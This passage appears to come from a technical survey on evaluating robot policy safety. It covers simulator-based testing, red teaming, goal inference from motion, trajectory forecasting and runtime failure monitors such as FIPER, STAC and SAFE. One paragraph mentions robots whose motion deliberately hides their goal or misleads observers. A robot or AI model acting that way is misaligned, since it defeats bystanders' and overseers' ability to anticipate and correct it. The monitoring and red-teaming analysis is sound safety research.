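| *Physical Canvas* | three policies on four tasks (mean over tasks) | 0.89 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | six general-purpose policies | 0.98 |

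These figures can't be used to rank the simulators, because each study used its own policies and tasks. But the choice of simulator matters. On the same 12 pairs where ProWorld reached 0.95, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano reached 0.67 and Ctrl-World reached 0.33, which is a reason to treat Ctrl-World's results in the experiment by Qiao and colleagues with caution.

The highest figure in the table also comes from an easier test. The simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions for each run, so the policy never responded to a generated image. The errors that build up in a closed loop therefore couldn't affect its actions.

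A high correlation doesn't make the predicted rates correct. A simulator that always predicted half the true success rate would score a perfect 1. The line fitted to ProWorld's results, in percentage points, is

$$\text{simulated} = 0.82 \times \text{real} + 10.53$$

According to this line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would succeed 19% of the time in simulation, and one that succeeds 90% of the time in reality would succeed 84% of the time in simulation. An assessor with enough real runs to fit such a line can correct the simulated rates. Without those runs, the assessor can use the simulator to tell which of two policies is better, but not to establish that either is good enough.

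The success rates measured in real runs are uncertain too. *PlayWorld* used 20 real runs per policy, so a policy that succeeded in half of them could plausibly have a true success rate of about 30% to 70%.

Several simulators make robots look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that policies made more progress in both of its world models than on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a typical cause, where the gripper misses an object but the video shows the task completed anyway. Additional training on the outcomes of different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulation. ProWorld's predictions for weak policies also became less optimistic when its training data included failures. For a safety assessor, optimism is more dangerous than pessimism because it hides the failures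 the test is supposed to find.

Assessors also want to know more than the success rate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator should preserve a policy's risk profile. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests something similar, whether world models reproduce the type of failure and the stage at which it happens. Six models simulated a humanoid robot sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and which model was most accurate depended on the task and the aspect of failure measured. A simulator could also match the robot's overall success rate but fail on different runs. If a robot and its simulation each drop half the glasses, independently of each other, the simulation is no better than a coin toss at predicting whether the robot will drop a particular glass.

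### Searching for failures before deployment

An assessor can also use a simulator for red teaming, which means looking for dangerous behaviour. The Veo researchers generated scenes that contained a hazard and kept those in which neither the instruction nor the picture alone revealed whether the task was safe. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

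This is useful evidence because a single confirmed case proves that the policy can behave dangerously. Finding no such case is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because Veo still has trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one of its videos an object appeared from nowhere. Its eight-second runs would also miss anything that goes wrong later.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, estimate how much a change of conditions will harm a policy without simulating any runs. Their method, RoboART, assumes that a policy is likely to fail when its starting image looks unfamiliar to it. It has four steps:

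1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs and have an image editor change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A vision-language model checks the edits and picks the best of four.
2. Pass each edited image through the policy and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Measure how far these activations are from those for the most similar ordinary images.
4. Count the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.

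The predicted success rate under change $f$ is then

$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images that count as anomalies. The threshold comes from conformal prediction. It is set so that the formula gives roughly the right answer in ordinary conditions. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time there, so about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalies.

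Majumdar and colleagues tested 12 changes in more than 500 trials on a real arm that grasped objects. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlations between the predicted and actual orders of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7. With about 20 trials per change, the measured rate for a policy that succeeds half the time would be off by about 0.09 on average from chance alone. An error of 0.10 is therefore close to the smallest this experiment could have shown, while 0.19 reflects real inaccuracy in the predictions.

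RoboART correctly predicted some surprising results, including that a slightly different table height would hurt one policy more than a person standing nearby would. The new height cut the policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The policy had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions, which might have been expected to prepare it for a small change in height. Not every robot is this sensitive to table height. In simulated tests of GreenWAM, moving the table up or down by 3 cm lowered success by only 8%.

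RoboART can also help decide what to train on next. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted performance. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under those changes.

Some of the error comes from the edited images, which don't change shadows correctly when the lighting changes and may show the same new object differently in two camera views. But Majumdar and colleagues still got average errors of 0.20 and 0.21 when they used real photographs of the changed scenes. They had only a fifth as many photographs as edited images, which adds noise, but the result suggests better image editing alone wouldn't fix the predictions. An unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure, and a run that starts from a familiar one can still go wrong later.

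RoboART also can't detect a change that the camera can't see. A full metal coffee pot with its lid on looks the same as an empty one, so both get the same predicted success rate, even if the robot can lift only the empty one.

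## Inferring a robot's goal and path by watching it

A diner at the canteen table can only watch the robot's arm, and can't read its weights or plans or run it in a simulator. Watching still helps, since people often guess what a moving hand is reaching for well before it arrives. Some researchers have developed ways to calculate the goal of a movement, and others train networks on recorded movement to forecast where something will go next. Neither method needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

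### Working backward from efficient movement

A planning program looks for an efficient path to a given goal. Inverse planning reverses this by looking for the goal that would make an observed path efficient. The observer assumes that the robot doesn't waste effort, so a goal becomes less likely as the path becomes a more roundabout way of reaching it.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled a human observer in this way, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full derivation. The observer needs a list of possible goals and a cost for moving, such as the length of the path. Let $S$ be the hand's starting point, $Q$ its position now, $C$ the cost of its path so far, and $V_G(Q)$ the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to goal $G$. Then

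$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\!\Big(-\big[\,C + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,\big]\Big)\,P(G)$$

The square brackets contain the waste, which is the total cost if the robot takes the best route to $G$ from here, minus the cost of the best route from the start. $P(G)$ is the prior probability the observer gave the goal before the hand moved, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential makes a wasteful path unlikely but never impossible. Strictly, the observer should consider every path the robot might still take to each goal, but Dragan and Srinivasa simplify by using only the lowest-cost one.

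Suppose there are two cups, each of which would cost 10 to reach from the start. The hand has spent 4, and from its present position it would cost another 6.2 to reach cup A or 8 to reach cup B. The waste is $4 + 6.2 - 10 = 0.2$ for A and $4 + 8 - 10 = 2$ for B. With equal priors,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2} + e^{-2}} = \frac{0.819}{0.819 + 0.135} \approx 0.86$$

The observer repeats the calculation as the hand moves. Prior knowledge can outweigh the evidence from the movement. If the robot takes cup B nine times out of ten, the same path gives A a probability of only 0.40.

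The answer also depends on how strongly the observer penalises waste. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a number $\lambda$ that represents the observer's inattention. With $\lambda = 3$, the 0.86 in the example falls to 0.65, and with a very large $\lambda$ the observer can't tell the cups apart.

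### Detours and goals missing from the list

The formula can't show whether the robot is behaving oddly, because the cost so far, $C$, is the same for every goal and cancels out. If the hand had taken a roundabout path to the same point, at a cost of 9, the waste would be 5.2 for A and 7 for B. Neither goal explains such a path well, but the difference is still 1.8, so A still gets 0.86. To detect odd behavior, an observer has to look at the waste itself. If even the best goal on the list has a waste of 5.2, either the list or the assumed cost is probably wrong.

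This check can miss a goal that isn't on the observer's list. Suppose the arm is heading for an unlisted napkin just past cup A, and the path cost to the napkin was 10 from the start and is 6 from here. The arm has wasted nothing on the way there. The formula gives A a probability of 0.86, and A's waste of 0.2 looks normal. If the napkin were on the list, the probabilities would be 0.51 for the napkin, 0.42 for A and 0.07 for B.

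Learned policies make this problem worse because they can pursue goals that no observer would think of. When researchers injected recorded activations into π0.5, for example, the arm reached for an empty spot on the table where an object used to be, which an observer is unlikely to have listed as a possible goal.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan and colleagues distinguish between predictability and legibility, two properties of motion that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

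The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. As *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a straight reach towards one of two adjacent targets is efficient and therefore predictable, but ambiguous. A path that curves away from the other target early on is less efficient but reveals the goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts for a time $T$:

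$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for early moments than for late ones. If the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.5 for the first half of a reach and 1 after that, the score is 0.63. If the probability rises to 1 after a quarter of the reach, the score is 0.78.

When a program searches for the path with the highest score, the robot's hand swings out to the side, away from the other object. The formula produces this exaggeration without anyone programming it in. But the cost of the path so far cancels out, so the score does not penalize wider swings. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set an upper limit on the cost of the whole path.

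Legibility can also conflict with safety. In one example, the more legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because moving to that side reveals the goal. Exaggerating a motion doesn't always make it more legible. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since any curve would suggest one of the others.

### What viewers could tell from the motion

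Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos in which a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reached for one of two nearby objects.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked some viewers to imagine the path to a known goal, then rate how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The straight path scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference was clear for the dot. The paper also reports a difference for the human arm, but the printed p-value of 0.28 would not support this and may be a misprint. For HERB, the straight path was no more predictable than the curved one.

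The researchers then asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. This is a problem for inverse planning in general, because the formula needs a measure of what counts as efficient for this robot, and people don't agree on one.

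To measure legibility, the researchers told other viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Viewers averaged 6.75 for the curved path and 5.73 for the straight one, compared with 2.5 for random guesses. The effect is real but small, since the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

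A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how exaggerated the dot's path could be. Scores rose with exaggeration, then levelled off. The researchers suspected that the scores did not reflect some viewers' confusion, since many viewers of the most exaggerated paths had stopped the video near the start. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement and then named the goal. They were more confident and more often right with moderate exaggeration than with either a straight path or an extreme curve. Viewers of the extreme curve were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The detour therefore affected viewers' judgments, although the formula does not account for it.

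### Forecasting several weighted futures

An observer can also use the goal probabilities to predict the path. In the example with the cups, the observer expects the most efficient path to A with probability 0.86 and the most efficient path to B with probability 0.14. Averaging the two paths would be a mistake, because the result ends between the cups, where the hand is unlikely to go.

Research on self-driving cars has taken this kind of forecast furthest. A neural network receives a map and the recent movements of nearby road users, and outputs several possible future paths, usually six, each with a confidence score. The network learns how road users move from recordings, so no one has to list the goals or define a cost function.

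Training such a network is awkward because each recording contains only one future. If a car turned left, the recording doesn't show that it might also have gone straight. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mode-as-Sequence* that the usual solution is to correct only the predicted path closest to what happened. This often leaves the network with several near-copies of the same path and no clear way to rank them. Their method, ModeSeq, produces the paths in order, with each one depending on those before it. Training rewards the first path that comes close to the real one and pushes later paths towards other possibilities. ModeSeq uses its confidence scores only to rank the paths, so they need not add up to 1, and a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance.

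Researchers measure the error as a distance, either averaged over the whole forecast or taken at its end. They often report the error of the best of the six paths. *HiMAP* (2026) counts a forecast as a miss if its final error exceeds 2 metres. The table shows results for four forecasting systems on Argoverse 2, a set of 250,000 driving scenes in which the network sees 5 seconds of movement and forecasts the next 6. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026) collected these figures in *MoCAR*.

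| System | Average error, one guess | Final error, one guess | Final error, best of six | Missed by all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRM | 2.37 m | 5.93 m | 1.81 m | 29% |
| QCNet | 1.69 m | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DONUT | 1.66 m | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| DeMo | 1.49 m | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% |

Xu and colleagues' own system has a final error of 4.08 m with one guess, about the same as DONUT's.

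The best-of-six figures measure the error of the best path, which nobody can identify until the six seconds are over. Anyone who has to act on a single forecast faces a larger error, more than three times as large for DeMo. A cautious driver could keep clear of all six paths, but would then avoid a lot of road unnecessarily, and all six would still be wrong in 13% of cases.

### How the error grows

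The table also allows a rough estimate of how quickly forecasts get worse. If the error grows as a power $p$ of time, the final error is $p + 1$ times the average error over the forecast. DeMo's final error with one guess is 2.5 times its average error, so $p$ is about 1.5. The error would then be about 0.25 m after one second, 1.3 m after three and 3.7 m after six, and doubling the length of the forecast would make the final error nearly three times as large.

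An exponent between 1 and 2 makes physical sense, because the error grows in proportion to time if the forecaster gets a car's speed wrong, and with the square of time if the car brakes or accelerates unexpectedly. An unforeseen acceleration of 1 metre per second squared shifts a car by half a metre in one second and by 4.5 metres in three.

Published scores can hide this growth in error. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, another large collection of driving scenes, networks use one second of movement to forecast the next eight. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual scores average the results at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The error at 8 seconds is therefore probably well above the published number.

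Forecasts are also less accurate when road users react to one another. In Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, each of the six forecasts had to describe the movements of several road users together. The winner was a faster version of ModeSeq. The best of its six forecasts had a final error of 1.69 m, but it missed in 37.8% of cases. ModeSeq missed in 12.4% of cases on Waymo's 2024 benchmark, which scores road users one at a time. A canteen at lunchtime is probably more like the interaction challenge, since diners move aside for the robot and the robot responds to them.

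These error distances don't apply to a canteen. A car at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds, so an error of 3.7 metres is about 6% of the distance travelled. A robot arm moves a much shorter distance, but it works much closer to people.

### When the moving thing is a robot

Most road users in these recordings are people, either driving or on foot, so a forecaster trained on the recordings learns human habits, which a robot may not share. Unlike people, though, robots of the same model can all run the same policy, so recordings of one help to forecast the others until a software update changes the policy. A later section covers a theorem on how little a robot's behaviour in familiar surroundings can reveal about its behaviour in new ones.

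The Sokoban experiment is one case in which the target was itself an artificial agent. Without access to MuZero's plan, the predictor was usually wrong about the agent's next five moves. Chung and colleagues had set the agents to take the action they rated most probable, and the game has fixed rules, so chance does not explain the errors. The missing information was mostly in MuZero's search. A robot can therefore be hard to predict from outside even if it never acts at random.

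### How well people predict machines

Bystanders have to predict a robot's behavior without a forecasting network, so the accuracy of their own predictions matters too. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict an AI agent and a human in lunar lander, a computer game in which the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds. They then watched the first 50 to 75% of recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI agent and 20 by a human operator, and guessed whether each would succeed. Correct guesses could earn them money.

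They were right about 68% of the time for the human and 59% for the AI. The gap was about the same whether or not the researchers said who was flying, so it came from how the AI flew, not from prejudice about machines. The human tended to steady the craft above the landing area and then descend. The AI often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground until it was between them. Someone expecting a human style of landing would think the AI was failing until the last moment.

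The participants' 59% accuracy for the AI was slightly lower than they would have scored by answering "success" every time, because 60% of the recorded landings succeeded. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this imbalance, was about 58% for the AI and 67% for the human. The participants therefore learned a little from watching the AI fly.

They were also unaware of the gap and estimated that they had done equally well for both. Participants who landed more often when they played the game themselves predicted no better than the rest, but thought they did. This suggests that a supervisor's confidence, or experience of doing the job by hand, is a poor guide for an assessor judging how well that supervisor can anticipate the machine.

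The experiment used one game and one AI agent with an unusual style, so it doesn't establish that machines are harder to predict in general. Kandul and colleagues mention earlier work in which people predicted image-recognition programs well but did much worse with programs that played strategy games. The participants also got no feedback between guesses, so they had little chance to learn how the AI flew. People who work beside a robot every day would have that chance. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which familiarity helped people predict a robot arm, but helped much less when the arm moved unnaturally.

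### Meeting a robot in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested people with a physical robot. In a hallway 2 metres wide, 45 participants walked back and forth to put stickers on boards at each end, while a wheeled robot came towards them at 0.33 metres per second. They had to work out how to pass the robot each time.

The robot used five strategies. One made its destination as clear as possible, which in a hallway means driving straight ahead. Three signalled which side the robot would pass on, and the fifth only avoided collisions. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the two were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, from centre to centre. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

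| What the robot's motion signalled | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's movement | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Revealing the robot's destination was no better than signalling nothing, and participants complained that the robot took the same path as they did. This makes sense, since people in a hallway can already see that the robot is going to the other end, but they need to know which side to walk on. Legible motion helps only if it gives bystanders the information they need.

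The times don't directly measure prediction, though. A robot that moves aside early resolves part of the conflict even if the person hasn't understood what it is doing, and the strategies with the longest times also did the most avoiding. When asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, participants rated all five strategies similarly, possibly because the question was about the destination, which was never in doubt.

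A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly, and the conflict was settled 2.35 seconds ahead with the best strategy, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. Their ratings of the strategies no longer differed significantly. So motion can still guide people who are barely paying attention to the robot, but asking them afterwards may not reveal this. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) summarises studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more trusting, but those feelings may not show whether people knew what the robot would do.

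### Lights, projected paths and speech

A robot can also announce its intentions with a lamp, a path projected on the floor or a spoken message. Goyal and colleagues mention lights and gestures as alternatives but tested only motion, so we can't tell from their experiment whether an indicator lamp like a car's would have resolved the conflict just as early.

Bayes' rule shows how the value of such a signal depends on its accuracy. In the example with the two cups, the movement favours A by about 6 to 1. Suppose a lamp indicates the robot's target and is right 95% of the time. If it indicates B, the probability of A falls from 0.86 to 0.24, so the lamp outweighs the movement. If the lamp is right only half the time, it should not change the estimate, and a bystander who trusts it would be worse off than one who ignores it. An assessor should therefore measure how often the signal matches what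 the robot then does, separately from whether people understand it.

How well a robot's signal matches its movement depends on where the signal comes from. A robot that plans its whole route can project that route on the floor, and the projection will be right unless the robot replans. π0 commits to only half a second of movement at a time, so a longer line on the floor would be a forecast and could be wrong. Speech is better suited to announcing a task than a movement, because it takes about two seconds to say "I'm going to pick up the glass", and by then the policy has computed several new action chunks. Dragan and Srinivasa note that other researchers have used the mathematics of legibility to word a robot's requests so that listeners understand them.

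Any of these signals can mislead, and so can motion. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a robot can use its actions to inform cooperative observers or to mislead adversarial ones. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers planning methods for legible and deliberately illegible motion. Inverse planning assumes the robot is trying to reach its goal efficiently. If its designers have shaped the motion to hide that goal, an observer who applies the formula may become confident of the wrong goal.

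## Alarms that forecast failure while the robot runs

Unlike a diner, who has only the arm's movements to go by, a program that runs alongside the robot can also use the camera images, the action chunks and sometimes the policy's activations. Its task is simpler too, because it only has to predict whether the run will fail, not the robot's path or goal. This failure monitor turns its inputs into a score and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold may vary over the run, because an arm about to grasp a glass may normally get a higher score than one moving through empty air. After an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to a safer behaviour or ask a person for help.

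Researchers mostly test the alarms, not the response to them. In *ReAP*'s real-robot tests, the monitor ran live on a two-armed robot, but its alarms did not affect what the robot did. This let researchers compare several monitors on identical runs, but the results don't show whether acting on the warnings would have prevented accidents.

### Forecasting a failure or noticing one

An alarm that sounds after a glass has hit the floor may still be useful, but it isn't a forecast. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish it from an alarm that sounds beforehand. They even give late alarms an advantage, because a monitor that reports a failure only once time has run out will nearly always be right.

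To reward early alarms, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, proposed timestep-wise accuracy. In its balanced form it is

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{caught}}\Big(1 - \frac{t_i}{T}\Big) + \frac{N_{\text{silent}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in a failed run, $T$ is the maximum length of a run, and $N_{\text{silent}}$ counts the successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that sounds at the first moment of every run scores 0.5. So does one that never sounds, and so does one that waits for the time limit. A useful monitor therefore has to beat 0.5, and the best averages in this section are only between 0.60 and 0.71.

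This score still measures time from the start of the run rather than from the start of the failure. *ReAP* estimates when each failure began by giving frames from the run to an AI model, Qwen3.5-9B. It tested nine monitors with π0 on simulated tabletop tasks, and six raised the alarm, on average, after the failure had begun. Two of the three early ones could barely distinguish failures from successes, so their alarms were early mainly because they went off so readily.

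### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A monitor's score has no natural unit, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Failed runs would help with that choice, but collecting them can mean breaking things. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only successful runs.

Suppose the canteen robot completes nine successful runs, whose highest scores are 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.1 and 5.2, and the engineer sets the threshold at 5.2. A tenth successful run under the same conditions is as likely as any of the other nine to have the highest score, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding 5.2 and triggering a false alarm.

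In general, with $M$ calibration runs and a chosen limit $\delta$ on false alarms, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the $M$ highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If $k$ is larger than $M$, there are too few runs for the limit. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs and a 1% limit needs 99. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their two real-robot tasks on ten runs and averaged the results over limits from 10% down to 1%. By this formula, ten runs are enough for the 10% limit but not for any lower one.

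The guarantee is that a new successful run, drawn from the same conditions as the calibration runs, has a probability of at most $\delta$ of triggering an alarm at any point. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With nine runs, there is a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) that all nine stay below a level that 20% of successful runs exceed. The true false alarm rate is then above 20%, instead of the intended 10%.

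The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that sounded at random in 10% of runs would also meet the 10% limit, and it would miss 90% of failures. Nor does a 10% limit on false alarms make an alarm 90% likely to be right, because that also depends on how many failures the monitor catches and how often the robot fails. The wording in *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which presents a monitor for VLAs, makes this easy to overlook. It says that when a score crosses the threshold, one can "declare a failure with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", where $\alpha$ is the limit on false alarms.

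A single threshold for the whole run has to allow for the most worrying moment of a successful run, so it may be too high everywhere else. Both monitors can instead use a band that changes over time:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + k\, s_t$$

The program uses some of the calibration runs to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment. It uses the rest to choose the factor $k$, so that the required share of successful runs stays below the line from start to finish. The function $s_t$ makes the band wider where successful runs normally vary more.

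The guarantee no longer holds if the threshold is set separately for each moment, at a level that only 10% of successful runs exceed at that moment. A run has many moments, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If 20 moments were independent, only 12% of successful runs would finish without an alarm. *ReAP* compared the two approaches on a monitor for OpenVLA. With the band, balanced accuracy was 0.74 and alarms came on average 45% of the way through failed runs. Separate thresholds raised alarms earlier, at 15%, but reduced balanced accuracy to 0.62.

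### Unfamiliar images and scattered actions

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues propose, needs no examples of failure. It combines two scores, one for how unfamiliar the images are and one for how uncertain the policy's actions are.

The image score uses two small networks, both of which receive the output of the policy's own image encoder. The first network, $g$, has random weights that never change. The researchers train the second, $f$, to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs:

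$$s_{\text{image}} = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The two agree on familiar images because $f$ was trained on them. The difference tends to be large on an unfamiliar image because $f$ was not trained on anything like it.

For the action score, the program draws many action chunks from the policy for the same observation, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. At each step of the chunk, it divides the space of gripper positions into cells and computes the entropy

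$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies over all the steps. Entropy works better here than the plain spread of the samples. Suppose the arm can pass a jug on the left or the right, and 32 samples divide into two tight groups of 16. The groups may be far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If the 32 samples are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, they lie closer together but the entropy is 3 bits.

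FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent moments, so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both totals are above their thresholds, because either score can rise in a successful run. An unfamiliar tablecloth raises the image score, for example, but the policy may still complete the task. The action score can rise briefly where the human demonstrators were inconsistent.

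Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They provoked failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The table gives averages over the five tasks, and alarm time is expressed as a share of the maximum run length.

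| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 30% |
| both scores are high | conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 47% |
| both scores are high | conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 45% |
| either score is high | separate for each moment | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 2% |
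| either score is high | conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 8% |
| either score is high | conformal, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 20% |

The headline result, in the first row, uses thresholds that carry no guarantee. The second row uses a guaranteed band and has the same balanced accuracy, but it catches fewer failures and raises the alarm later. Requiring both scores also preserves the guarantee. If each score alone gives at most 10% false alarms, the combination does too, whereas a monitor that sounds on either score could reach 20%.

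The conformal thresholds were meant to keep false alarms within limits that averaged 5.5%, but the monitor sounded in 16% of successful runs with the band and 13% with the constant threshold. This is probably because most of the test runs took place in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained the image score on the calibration runs, though they acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate runs.

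Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. In some runs of the rope task, the researchers twisted the rope about its own axis, which made it spring back after the robot put it down. The first images couldn't have revealed this. FIPER raised an alarm in every failed run, on average a third of the way through the 70 steps allowed, but also in 30% of the successful runs. There were only 20 test runs. The researchers didn't record when each failure began, so these alarm times can't be converted into lead times.

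### Disagreement between successive chunks

STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the actions that consecutive chunks predict for the period where they overlap. In π0, for example, the unused second half of each chunk covers the same period as the first half of the next. If the policy is acting consistently, the two predictions should be similar. STAC draws many samples of each, measures the distance between the two distributions, and adds up these distances over the run.

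Römer and colleagues found that STAC has a weakness on tasks that the robot can do in several ways. Before the arm commits to passing the jug on the left, some of its sampled chunks pass on the left and others on the right. Afterwards they all pass on the left, so STAC measures a large change even though the robot has only made a choice. STAC's balanced accuracy was 0.88 on the chair task but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on the block-sorting task, which has many such choices.

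Adding up the differences over the whole run also makes the total depend on the run's length, which can reveal the outcome. When Römer and colleagues applied this kind of running total to several scores, accuracy sometimes improved, but the alarms came much later. They concluded that the method identifies failed runs mainly by their length, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast.

STAC also takes a lot of computation. On *ReAP*'s hardware, π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to produce one chunk, and STAC with 32 samples took 224. FIPER took about as long because it also needs many samples. STAC can't be used with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so produces no overlapping actions to compare.

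### Recognising failure in the activations

Gu and colleagues plotted the activations of the policy π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as a series of symbols called tokens, during ten simulated tasks. In failed runs, the activations tended to move into one region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE, the monitor based on this finding, is a small network that reads the activations of the policy's last layer. In one version, it converts the activations $e_\tau$ at each moment into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up:

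$$s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ maps its output into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike FIPER, SAFE learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Engineers label each run as a success or a failure but don't have to mark when the failure began. The network adds less than a millisecond to the policy's computation time.

The main test used tasks left out of the monitor's training. On LIBERO, a run's length could reveal its outcome, so Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the point when the shortest one ended. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

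| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Distance to activations from earlier runs | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| STAC, one sample | not applicable | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| STAC, ten samples | not applicable | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
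| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.62 |
| Average token uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.59 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.54 |

The last two rows use the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own tokens, which take little computation to obtain. For OpenVLA, they were close to useless for predicting failure. A token's probability measures only how clearly the policy favors one movement, so a policy can assign a high probability to a movement that fails.

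SAFE has the best average, but a simple measure of distance to stored activations does better for π0-FAST and needs no trained network. The averages cover different sets of policies because some signals aren't available for every policy.

Results on a real robot were much weaker. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. On tasks left out of training, no method had a ROC-AUC above 0.64. The activations from failed runs no longer clustered in one region, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of tasks and failures. The examples they show also look more like detection than forecasting. In one, SAFE raised the alarm after the robot had frozen, and in another after the object had slipped from the gripper.

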